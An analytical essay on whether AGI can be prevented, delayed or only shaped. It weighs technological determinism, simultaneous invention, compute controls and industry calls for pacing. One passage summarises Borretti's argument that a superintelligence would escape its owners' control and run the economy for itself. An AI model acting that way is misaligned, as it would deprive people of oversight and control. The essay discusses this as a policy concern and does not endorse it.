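# Can the development of AGI be prevented, or only shaped?

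## What it would mean to prevent, delay or shape AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. A handful of companies are trying to build it. People have long argued over whether anyone could stop them, or whether governments and companies can only influence when AGI arrives and what it is like.

In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and xAI founder Elon Musk supported the idea. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. In November, Amodei renewed the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both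 infeasible and undesirable".

"Infeasible" is a prediction about how rivals and governments would behave, and only this claim bears on whether prevention is possible. "Undesirable" is a judgement about the benefits people would forgo and which states might build AI first. The two claims need different support, and a reader can accept either without the other.

### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It differs from AGI in level of ability, which is separate from generality. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that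 AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to learn from the whole internet first.

Companies use the term "AGI" loosely. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler's somewhat mocking account of the briefing, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on one.

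The test results that the society gathered for Astra show that a single model's ability can vary widely by task. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on a test of operating an ordinary computer and 57.9 per cent on one of work at a command line. Its score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, also depended on the software used with it. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Progress since then has been quick. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the upheaval among mathematicians after an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their field. AI also writes most of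 the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

By the definition above, the AI of December 2026 has passed most experts in some fields and remains patchy in others. For anyone who already counts it as AGI, it is too late to prevent AGI, and the open question is superintelligence. Much of the current debate concerns AI somewhere between this and superintelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) worries about "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

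### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text is split into small pieces called tokens, and each token is turned into numbers. The network combines these numbers with its weights to produce a probability for every token that might come next.

The network's weights start out random, so its first guesses are worthless. During training, the developer's software feeds in a passage, compares the network's guess with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. To guess well, the network has to learn grammar and a lot about the world, which is why this simple exercise produces such broad abilities. Developers then train it further on tasks with results they can check, such as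 writing programs that must run.

All this takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens, then by six. A hypothetical network with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 475 years to finish, which is why developers need buildings full of chips. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about seventeen days.

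As developers add compute and training tasks, models also get predictably better at almost every mental skill anyone has measured. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document these trends, known as scaling laws. A company with enough money can therefore improve its models without waiting for a new idea.

| Input or product | What it consists of | What a newcomer needs in order to have it |
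|---|---|---|
| Methods | Network designs, training procedures, code | A published paper, or an employee who knows the unpublished parts |
| Data | Text, images, practice tasks | A copy of the files, some of which their owners keep private |
| Compute | Chips, data centres, electricity | Factories to make the chips, money to buy them and power to run them |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | A copy of one large file, and chips to run it |

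Methods, data and weights are information, which is easy to copy. Compute is a physical good, so governments can count it, license it or refuse to export it. Both sides of the dispute therefore have some evidence for their view. Amodei calls the formula for powerful AI so simple that it almost emerges spontaneously from data and raw computation, and a few lines later he proposes to hold back autocracies by denying them chips.

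The physical barrier has two weaknesses. One is algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. The other is theft or release of the weights, since whoever has them can skip training. Anthropic postponed its next large training run from November 2026 to January partly to guard its weights better, as Landymore reported. Some developers release their weights for anyone to download. Users can then alter these open models, which makes them harder to control, according to the AFP explainer *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Geo News, 2026).

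### Preventing, delaying and shaping

Preventing AGI means that nobody ever builds it. Delaying it means that it arrives years or decades later than it otherwise would. Shaping it means influencing who builds it, in what order its abilities and safeguards appear, and what controls its builders work under. A halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, could prevent or delay AGI, depending on how long it lasts. Pacing, the deliberate slowing that Amodei and Altman support, can only delay and shape it.

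Preventing AGI is much harder than delaying or shaping it, because prevention has to succeed every year. Suppose a worldwide ban had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year. It would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years, 36 per cent of lasting fifty and 13 per cent of lasting a century. In reality, the yearly risk would change. It might fall as countries got used to the ban, or rise as cheaper chips and better methods brought AGI within reach of smaller groups. Even a ban that would probably collapse eventually could be a very effective way to delay AGI.

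The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that even an extra year or two spent making models reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the danger.

The case for shaping AGI rests on the premise that the way it is developed affects how dangerous it is. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has fixed odds of causing disaster. He argues that whether a criminal can use a model to build a weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it. In practice, shaping AGI also means delaying it, because safeguards take time. Altman acknowledged this in a passage that Huamani quotes, writing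 that progress should be slower than it could be because safety measures carry significant costs.

A person may also want to build one kind of AI and prevent another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, commits the company to building smarter AI but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. The company suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gave the correct next token a one-in-four chance would score 4. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke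 it. Without those details, the proposal is a conditional wish to prevent superintelligence, and it does not restrict AGI.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call AGI inevitable may mean that someone will build it some day if research continues. They may mean something stronger, that it will come within decades under any policy governments could realistically adopt. Or they may mean that nothing anyone does will change when it arrives.

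Writers often support the strongest of these claims with evidence for the weakest. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humans invented the transistor, and perhaps from the time they learned to control fire. Even if AGI has been inevitable since engineers built the first transistor in 1947, it could arrive in 2030 or in 2130, so its inevitability doesn't show that nobody can influence the date. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run delayed its next model. Rivals went on working, so the effect on when AGI arrives may be tiny, but the fixed-date claim requires that this choice and every larger one have no effect at all.

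Amodei does not hold the fixed-date view. He argues that export controls could slow authoritarian states for a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. In the same pages, he argues that stopping altogether is not a realistic policy. If one company holds back, he says, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies hold back, authoritarian states will carry on because nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop.

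The weak point in any claim of this kind is its judgment of what is "realistic", because a forecast based on what is politically possible can go out of date within months. In January Amodei considered even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was asking for slower progress across the industry. The year or two he hopes for may be no more than the "slight moderation" he had allowed for all along. But several of his main competitors endorsed in September a course that he had found hard to imagine in January.

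Preventing AGI is possible only if it never has to arrive. Delaying it requires only that the date can be moved. Shaping it could work even if the date were fixed, provided that the builders still had choices about how to proceed.

### Who holds which position

The founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, take the most determinist position, arguing that human choices barely alter the course of technology. The manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, likewise describes progress as an engine that "cannot be stopped", as quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely in his newsletter, Obsolete. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Nvidia's Huang oppose a coordinated slowdown and want each company to set its own pace, Huamani reports. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk expect development to continue but want it slower.

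Others object to letting the companies set the pace. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomes deliberate pacing but wants other countries and academic researchers to share control of it. Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Lovely goes further, arguing that no technology, including AGI, is inevitable, because each results from deliberate human choices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, wants governments to agree on an international halt.

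### What different kinds of evidence can show

Some of these claims are easier to test than others. One clear case of a policy that moved the date would refute the fixed-date view. Permanent prevention can never be proved, because even a long record of restraint would not show that restraint will last forever. The claim about realistic policy is harder to settle than either, because it depends on both how fast the technology spreads and what governments are willing to do.

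Arguments and mathematical models of rivalry can show what follows from a set of assumptions, for instance that companies will race if each expects the others to continue. Whether companies do expect this has to be established by evidence. Drawing lessons from cases in which governments held a technology back requires an argument that AI resembles those cases in the respects that mattered. Measurements of how quickly rivals catch up are more exact, but they apply to the conditions under which researchers took them. If controls on chip exports have slowed a country down, partial restraint works to some degree, but that is far from proof that a complete halt would hold. A draft treaty may explain how inspectors would detect cheating and still leave open whether any state would sign.

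Surveys and public statements about AGI need particular care, because the belief that it is inevitable helps drive its development. According to Lovely, people inside the AI companies commonly reason that if they do not build AGI, someone less responsible will. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and a belief that AGI is inevitable could be self-fulfilling in the same way. When most developers tell a pollster that AGI is coming soon, their answer reflects how hard they intend to work on it as well as what they expect to happen.

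## The argument that technology follows a fixed course

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the best-known recent case for technological determinism about AI. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. They write about AI that fully replaces human workers, including in physical work. This goes somewhat further than AGI, but the argument, which has five steps, is the same for both.

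1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses.
2. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, and several people often make the same one independently.
3. Societies that have never been in contact develop similar technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. When a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
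5. AI that replaces workers would give its adopters such an advantage.

They conclude that someone will build this AI whatever anyone decides now, and that the only real choice is whether to speed up its development or wait for others to build it.

To support the last step, they compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could send robots into a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to almost every job, so they conclude that machines that replace people will beat tools that only help them.

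Barnett and colleagues end with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Mechanize gains if engineers believe its argument. That is a good reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make any of the five steps false. Luke Drago, one of the company's main critics, has a business interest too. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual people, and he hopes such systems will help them compete with full automation.

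The conclusion is also milder than the title. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans can delay a technology and that governments may be able to regulate its use, and deny only that people can forgo it permanently. They also concede that the date can move when they invite engineers to speed things up. They leave less room for shaping AI, since they expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and manner.

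### The order of inventions

Everyone in this dispute accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but this dependence determines less about the course of technology than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Telescopes and microscopes both need lenses, but neither needs the other, so either could have come first. Three inventions that don't depend on one another can arrive in six different orders. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) gives the example of computer security, where engineers don't need to develop new means of attack before new means of defence.

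He wants people to use this freedom to develop protective or beneficial technologies before dangerous ones, a strategy its advocates call differential technological development. He argues that governments did this with renewable energy when they subsidised it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. The United States did it when it paid for the Moon landings without waiting for a market.

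Drago also cites the AI industry as an example. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a nonprofit that could offer them no return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer.

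"Decades" is a guess. Other researchers might have found something like the transformer within a few years. Still, his examples show that decisions about money can bring a technology forward. They are weaker evidence that people can hold one back, because one rich government or company can speed up a technology alone, but slowing it down requires the cooperation of everyone capable of building it.

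### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Each dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through it. Smelters still use this process.

The telephone was an even closer race. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, according to Barnett and colleagues. Western Union bought the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company over them. The dispute cost millions of dollars before Bell won in 1879, as the technology writer Brian Potter recounts in an extract on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

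Sociologists have collected cases of independent invention for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know this in advance. Robert Merton found 261 examples in 1961, and he observed that scholars had discovered multiple discovery itself several times (Potter, in the same *(Roughly) Daily* extract). Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions in need of explanation. The writer Kevin Kelly went further in *Convergence* (2010), suggesting that if we could rewind history and replay it, much the same inventions should appear in much the same order.

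These cases are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one particular inventor. If Bell had given up in 1875, Gray would probably have produced a telephone at about the same time. Similarly, closing one AI company would be unlikely to prevent AGI while its rivals carried on.

But a list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that nobody compiled these lists by taking a full sample of ideas and counting how many had more than one discoverer. The lists also come from fields in which people were free to compete and had reason to. Western Union spent a fortune fighting over the telephone because people wanted it, and Hall and Héroult could run their furnaces without hiding them from inspectors.

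In a simple model of invention, many people search independently, and each has a small chance of success in a given decade. If the average number who succeed is λ, the probability that exactly k succeed is close to λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, the Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody succeeds is therefore about e^(−λ).

| Average number of successful searchers in a decade (λ) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it |
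|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

When λ is 1, about two in five of the inventions that appear have more than one inventor. A historian would call simultaneous invention common, yet more than a third of the possible inventions are still missing at the end of the decade. AI is a crowded field, so it is probably closer to the top row, where λ is 5. Losing half the searchers in that row would raise the chance of failure only from 0.7 to 8 per cent. But a ban that removed 99 per cent of them would reduce λ to 0.05, and the average wait for the invention would be 200 years if nothing else changed.

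Chips would also get cheaper, and the search would get easier. People working in secret might learn from one another, which the model doesn't account for. But the model does show that progress in a field can depend heavily on the total effort people put into it, even if losing any one inventor would make little difference.

### How soon inventions follow

Potter has tried to measure the delay between when inventions become possible and when someone makes them. He was struck that the scientific ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. So he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate two dates for each of 166 major inventions: the earliest at which someone could plausibly have made it, and the earliest at which making it would have been straightforward.

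The results, in a second, longer extract on (Roughly) Daily, mostly support the determinists. Ninety per cent of the inventions appeared within 50 years of the "straightforward" date, and 64 per cent within 50 years of the "plausible" one. The delays also became shorter over time. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three quarters appeared within ten years of the straightforward date. Electronic inventions had the shortest delays and medical ones the longest. Thirty inventions had average delays of more than a century, and eight had delays of more than a thousand years, but all but one of the thirty date from before 1900.

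Potter warns that these dates are an AI model's best guesses. Even with better estimates, his list would include only things that someone eventually invented, and leave out anything people could have made but never did. It is useful for estimating how long successful inventions were delayed, but it can't show that every possible invention eventually gets made.

Barnett and colleagues used the revenue of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, to infer when the world first had enough compute to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. They put the date at around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

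Two years is short, but the figure depends on the starting point. Counting from the last ingredient to arrive always gives the shortest gap. Counting from the method gives five years, since Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. People also chose to produce the chips, and Nvidia made so many because customers kept ordering more. This is also a single case, in which no government was trying to stop OpenAI. It suggests that an eager, well-funded company will quickly use the compute it can get, but it doesn't show how long the gap would be under a ban.

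Even a short gap between having enough compute to build a system and building it leaves room for a useful delay. GPT-4 arrived about a year or two after the compute needed to train it became available, and Amodei wants about that much extra time for safety work.

### Societies without contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues observe that both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used currency, and had a monarch, a nobility, tax officials and a professional army. They compare this to vertebrates and octopuses, which separately evolved eyes that work like a camera.

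They also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations converged on, but Drago disputes this example. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built long, raised roads but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. He adds that the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years, and that many societies never formed a state.

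The wheel is a better example of an invention people had but didn't use than of one they failed to invent. It may have been less useful on steep ground without oxen. Even so, local conditions determined whether a known technology spread, so they mattered more than the comparison of technology to a stream running into a valley suggests.

The timing of inventions is a bigger problem for the argument. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. If independent inventions can be that far apart, convergence cannot be used to predict whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2230. No second civilisation is developing AI in isolation, either. Researchers in California and China read the same papers, so when they arrive at the same methods, they may be copying each other rather than discovering the methods independently.

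### Advantages too large to refuse

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments have restricted nuclear power and that nobody has developed human cloning. They argue that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They say restraint failed when a technology offered a unique advantage, and they cite nuclear weapons, strong encryption and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery.

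Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues have changed their claim. They first said that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but now say this only of technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He calls the new claim unfalsifiable, because if people held a technology back, its advantage must have been too small. His objection is fair to the essay, since Barnett and colleagues judge each technology's advantage already knowing whether it was held back. A proper test would rate the advantage first and then check whether restraint held. Their claim could pass such a test, but they have not tried it.

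A stronger objection is about who gets the advantage. Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) is a reply to the belief that superintelligence must come because refusing to build it would be like leaving a trillion-dollar bill on the ground. Borretti answers that people would not get to keep the money, since a vastly more capable AI would escape their control and run the new economy for itself. If governments came to believe this, they would see superintelligence as a danger to its owner, and the claim that its advantages are irresistible would not apply. But many governments and companies don't believe it. The objection is also weaker against AGI that stays under human control, which could make its owners rich before anyone found out whether the next step was safe.

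Borretti also asks how AGI can be inevitable if it depends on so few people. He counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. He leaves out Google DeepMind, but his point still holds with three companies. The companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance, and the same small group of specialists moves between them. A technology is easier to regulate when fewer people and companies can develop it, at least until the methods get cheaper.

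Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, traces the determinist attitude to the industry's leaders. In 2019 Altman told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the building of the first atomic bomb. Lovely replies that people choose to make technology. That is true, but free choices can still add up to a predictable result, as they do when drivers cause a traffic jam at eight in the morning. To show that AGI is avoidable, Lovely needs evidence that enough people could choose differently at the same time.

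In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit concedes that humanity coordinates poorly now, but suggests that its ability to act deliberately has grown and could keep growing. Barnett and colleagues treat that ability as fixed. Kulveit may be right about the trend, but coordination would have to improve faster than AI does, and past growth doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

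In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated a more careful version of the idea, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By a possible technology he means one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

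The conjecture does not specify when a capability will be developed. Bostrom says that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities sooner, and he leaves open whether the Industrial Revolution would happen at the same time, or at all, if history were rerun. He also notes that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture is therefore compatible with both delaying and shaping AGI.

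Bostrom's argument is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent AGI. Its condition is that research as a whole continues, which would still hold under a ban on AGI alone. He expects progress in other fields to make a neglected technology easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough, or to open an indirect route to the same result. A lasting ban on AGI would therefore have to become stricter as chips, software and brain science advanced.

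Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. First, a capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. This seems unlikely for AGI, because evolution produced human brains even though it cannot plan ahead, and engineers have already built machines that surpass most experts in some fields. Second, people might never develop something that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on AGI would have this result. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban is impossible would therefore be circular, because the conjecture is true only if no such ban lasts.

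*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces a less cautious version of the argument back to the historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity, a point beyond which machine intelligence transforms human life, was inevitable. Ray Kurzweil later extended the exponential improvement of computer chips into a law covering the whole history of the universe.

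Fisher and Severini point out that anyone certain of this argument has to assume a lot: that intelligence is possible outside biology, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. AI's achievements since they wrote have made the first assumption much easier to accept. The other two are as uncertain as before, though sceptics who extrapolate curves have also been wrong. In the early 2000s Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

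Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. If so, maintaining the same pace of discovery requires doubling the effort every 13 years. Past progress has been steady partly because people kept paying more for it, and they could decide to stop. AI may reduce the need for more human effort by doing research itself, but someone would still have to pay for the compute.

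### The alarmed determinist

Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring material abundance, cures that greatly extend life and even control over pain and mood, so they conclude that people should speed it up. That conclusion does not follow from automation being inevitable. Borretti points out that nobody treats the certainty of death as a reason to die today.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger accepts much of the determinist picture but draws the opposite conclusion. The blogger believes that how people produce things largely determines how they live. Rice farming encourages cooperation between households because it needs shared irrigation, whereas a family can grow wheat alone. Societies that farmed with heavy ploughs, which made physical strength more valuable, became more patriarchal than those that used hoes. Modern governments treat their citizens fairly well partly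 because they need them to work. If AI does the work instead, citizens will have to rely on their rulers' kindness, which the blogger does not think is a good bet.

Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, has shared part of this worry. Drago points out that in early 2025 Barnett estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. Mechanize has since argued that redistribution would let most people live well without wages. That may be right, but redistribution depends on political choices, which Mechanize's founders otherwise think matter little.

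The blogger also corrects the picture of the stream. Plenty of the world's water is not in the ocean, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish have kept their way of life despite every modern incentive to give it up. (They do so inside a country that protects them, though, and their restraint has not stopped anyone else from developing anything.)

The blogger's comparison with the end of the British Empire is more useful. Britain was always going to lose its large colonies, the blogger argues, but the way it lost them had lasting effects. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully. In India, millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. If AGI is coming anyway, the speed and manner of its arrival could matter just as much, and hurrying gives people less time to prepare. The blogger still doesn't want the United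 States to stop on its own, and counts the lives that would be lost if progress were slower. A person can therefore believe that prevention is hopeless and that delay and shaping are urgent.

### How belief in inevitability can bring AGI about

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Suppose, for example, that a company would lose $10 billion by holding back and values avoiding the dangers of AGI at $100 billion. Holding back only helps if nobody else builds it. If the company thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that someone else will, the expected benefit of holding back is 5 per cent of $100 billion, or $5 billion, which is less than the cost, so the company builds. If it put the chance at 80 per cent, the expected benefit would be $20 billion and it would hold back.

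Now suppose there are five such companies. If they all start from 95 per cent, they all build, and each takes the behaviour of the other four as proof that it was right. If they all start from 80 per cent, none of them builds. The costs and the technology are the same in both cases, so the difference in beliefs alone decides the outcome. Real companies have more varied motives. Some care mainly about profit, and some think they can build AGI more safely than their rivals. If only one of them changed its mind, the outcome would be the same.

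The belief also affects people outside the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI attracts the investment that large-scale AI needs and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the systems people already use. Investors who expect AGI pay for more data centres, which bring it closer. The institute also called current models shallow, a judgement that AI's recent mathematical proofs have made out of date. Its argument about who gains from the belief doesn't depend on that judgement, but it doesn't show that the belief is false either, since people can also profit from a true forecast.

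The claim that a technology is inevitable can also help companies recruit, because an engineer who thinks the outcome is settled has less reason to refuse the job. Drago thinks companies such as Mechanize insist on it because they need scarce talent, for which Meta reportedly raised its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. A company that believes a technology is inevitable may still want to build it sooner or to own it, so Drago goes too far in adding that nobody who truly believed in inevitability would bother to recruit.

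People who fear AGI can also help bring it about. Borretti argues that many safety researchers take superintelligence for granted, so they look only for ways to make it go well and never consider trying to stop it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, similarly complains that in the public debate, people who accept AGI as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). If few people ask, politicians have little reason to develop the laws and agreements that a halt would need. When someone does propose a halt, the fact that politicians haven't seriously considered it then looks like evidence that it was never realistic.

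Belief alone does not produce a technology. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt to make broad advances in AI, partly because it feared that Japan would get there first. The AI Now Institute describes the programme as a failure even by its own standards. The officials had conviction and money, but the computers of the time were millions of times too weak for the methods that work today.

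## The argument that a simple, published method cannot be controlled

Developers no longer face the obstacle that defeated the Strategic Computing Initiative. They have computers fast enough for a method that works, and anyone can look the method up. In January 2026, Amodei gave this as his first reason for calling it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He added that rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on regardless. He described the situation as a trap because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and American policymakers had largely rejected even the mild restraints Anthropic proposed.

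Amodei compresses the argument into a single paragraph. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The core method is short and public.
2. People cannot unlearn it.
3. It works better with more compute.
4. Compute keeps getting cheaper.
5. Enough people want the result.

The conclusion that someone will build AGI depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the method will lead to AGI if developers add enough compute. This isn't guaranteed, because a method can keep improving and still level off before that point. The second is that no one can stop every developer who wants that compute from getting it.

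### A language model in 200 lines

In *microgpt* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, presents a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model without external software libraries. He spent about ten years reducing language models to their essentials and says he cannot simplify this one any further.

The program reads a list of 32,000 first names and learns to invent new ones. It uses 27 tokens, one for each letter and one to mark where a name begins and ends. The network has 4,192 weights. The program predicts each next token and adjusts its weights, as developers' software does with large models. Its error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens. To adjust the weights, it works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each one would alter the loss.

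Training on 1,000 names takes about a minute on a laptop and reduces the loss from about 3.3 to 2.37. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested for limiting superintelligence, falls from 27, equivalent to a blind guess among 27 tokens, to about 11. The program can then produce names such as Kamon, Karai and Vialan. A comment at the top of Karpathy's code reads, "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." ChatGPT runs on the same loop of predicting a token, choosing one and repeating.

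Nobody could withdraw this program now. Within about two months, commenters on the code had rewritten it in programming languages such as Rust and Zig and adapted it to compose melodies and tell stories in emoji. One commenter had an AI agent write a new version with only general guidance. The first two premises are therefore true of the core algorithm.

### What the short program leaves out

"Efficiency" covers nearly everything that makes AI expensive. Karpathy's program needs about 180 million operations, assuming six operations per weight per token (a rule of thumb) and seven predictions for an average name. The hypothetical network with 100 billion weights described earlier needs 6 × 10²⁴, about 34 million billion times as many. A laptop running at the small program's speed would take 65 billion years. One commenter made the program about 250 times faster by using a standard numerical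 library, but at that speed the laptop would still take 260 million years.

Karpathy lists what a commercial developer adds to the core algorithm. The training text runs to trillions of tokens, which engineers filter for quality and mix carefully. Thousands of chips process it for months. The best settings depend on the size of the network and the make-up of the data, and a wrong choice can waste millions of dollars, so teams first run many smaller experiments. Even then, the trained network can only continue documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on sample conversations and then on its own answers, after people or other programs have scored them. Karpathy says that these additions make the algorithm work at scale but don't change it.

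Some of this know-how is unpublished, but it is unlikely to remain scarce. Engineers take it with them when they change employers, and as models get better at engineering, a newcomer with a subscription to one can get some of the skill that used to require an experienced team. The shortage of skill will probably ease before the shortage of chips does.

Karpathy's earlier project, nanochat, shows how far an amateur can get. It contains a complete ChatGPT-style system in about 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). Four hours of training on eight rented Nvidia chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can just about hold a conversation. Twelve hours costs a little under $300 and produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Six years later, anyone with a few hundred dollars could train an equally capable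 model, but by then the most advanced models were far better.

### The bitter lesson

The claim that more compute makes AI work better owes much to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from trial, error and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. Methods that rely on researchers' own understanding of a problem do better at first, then level off.

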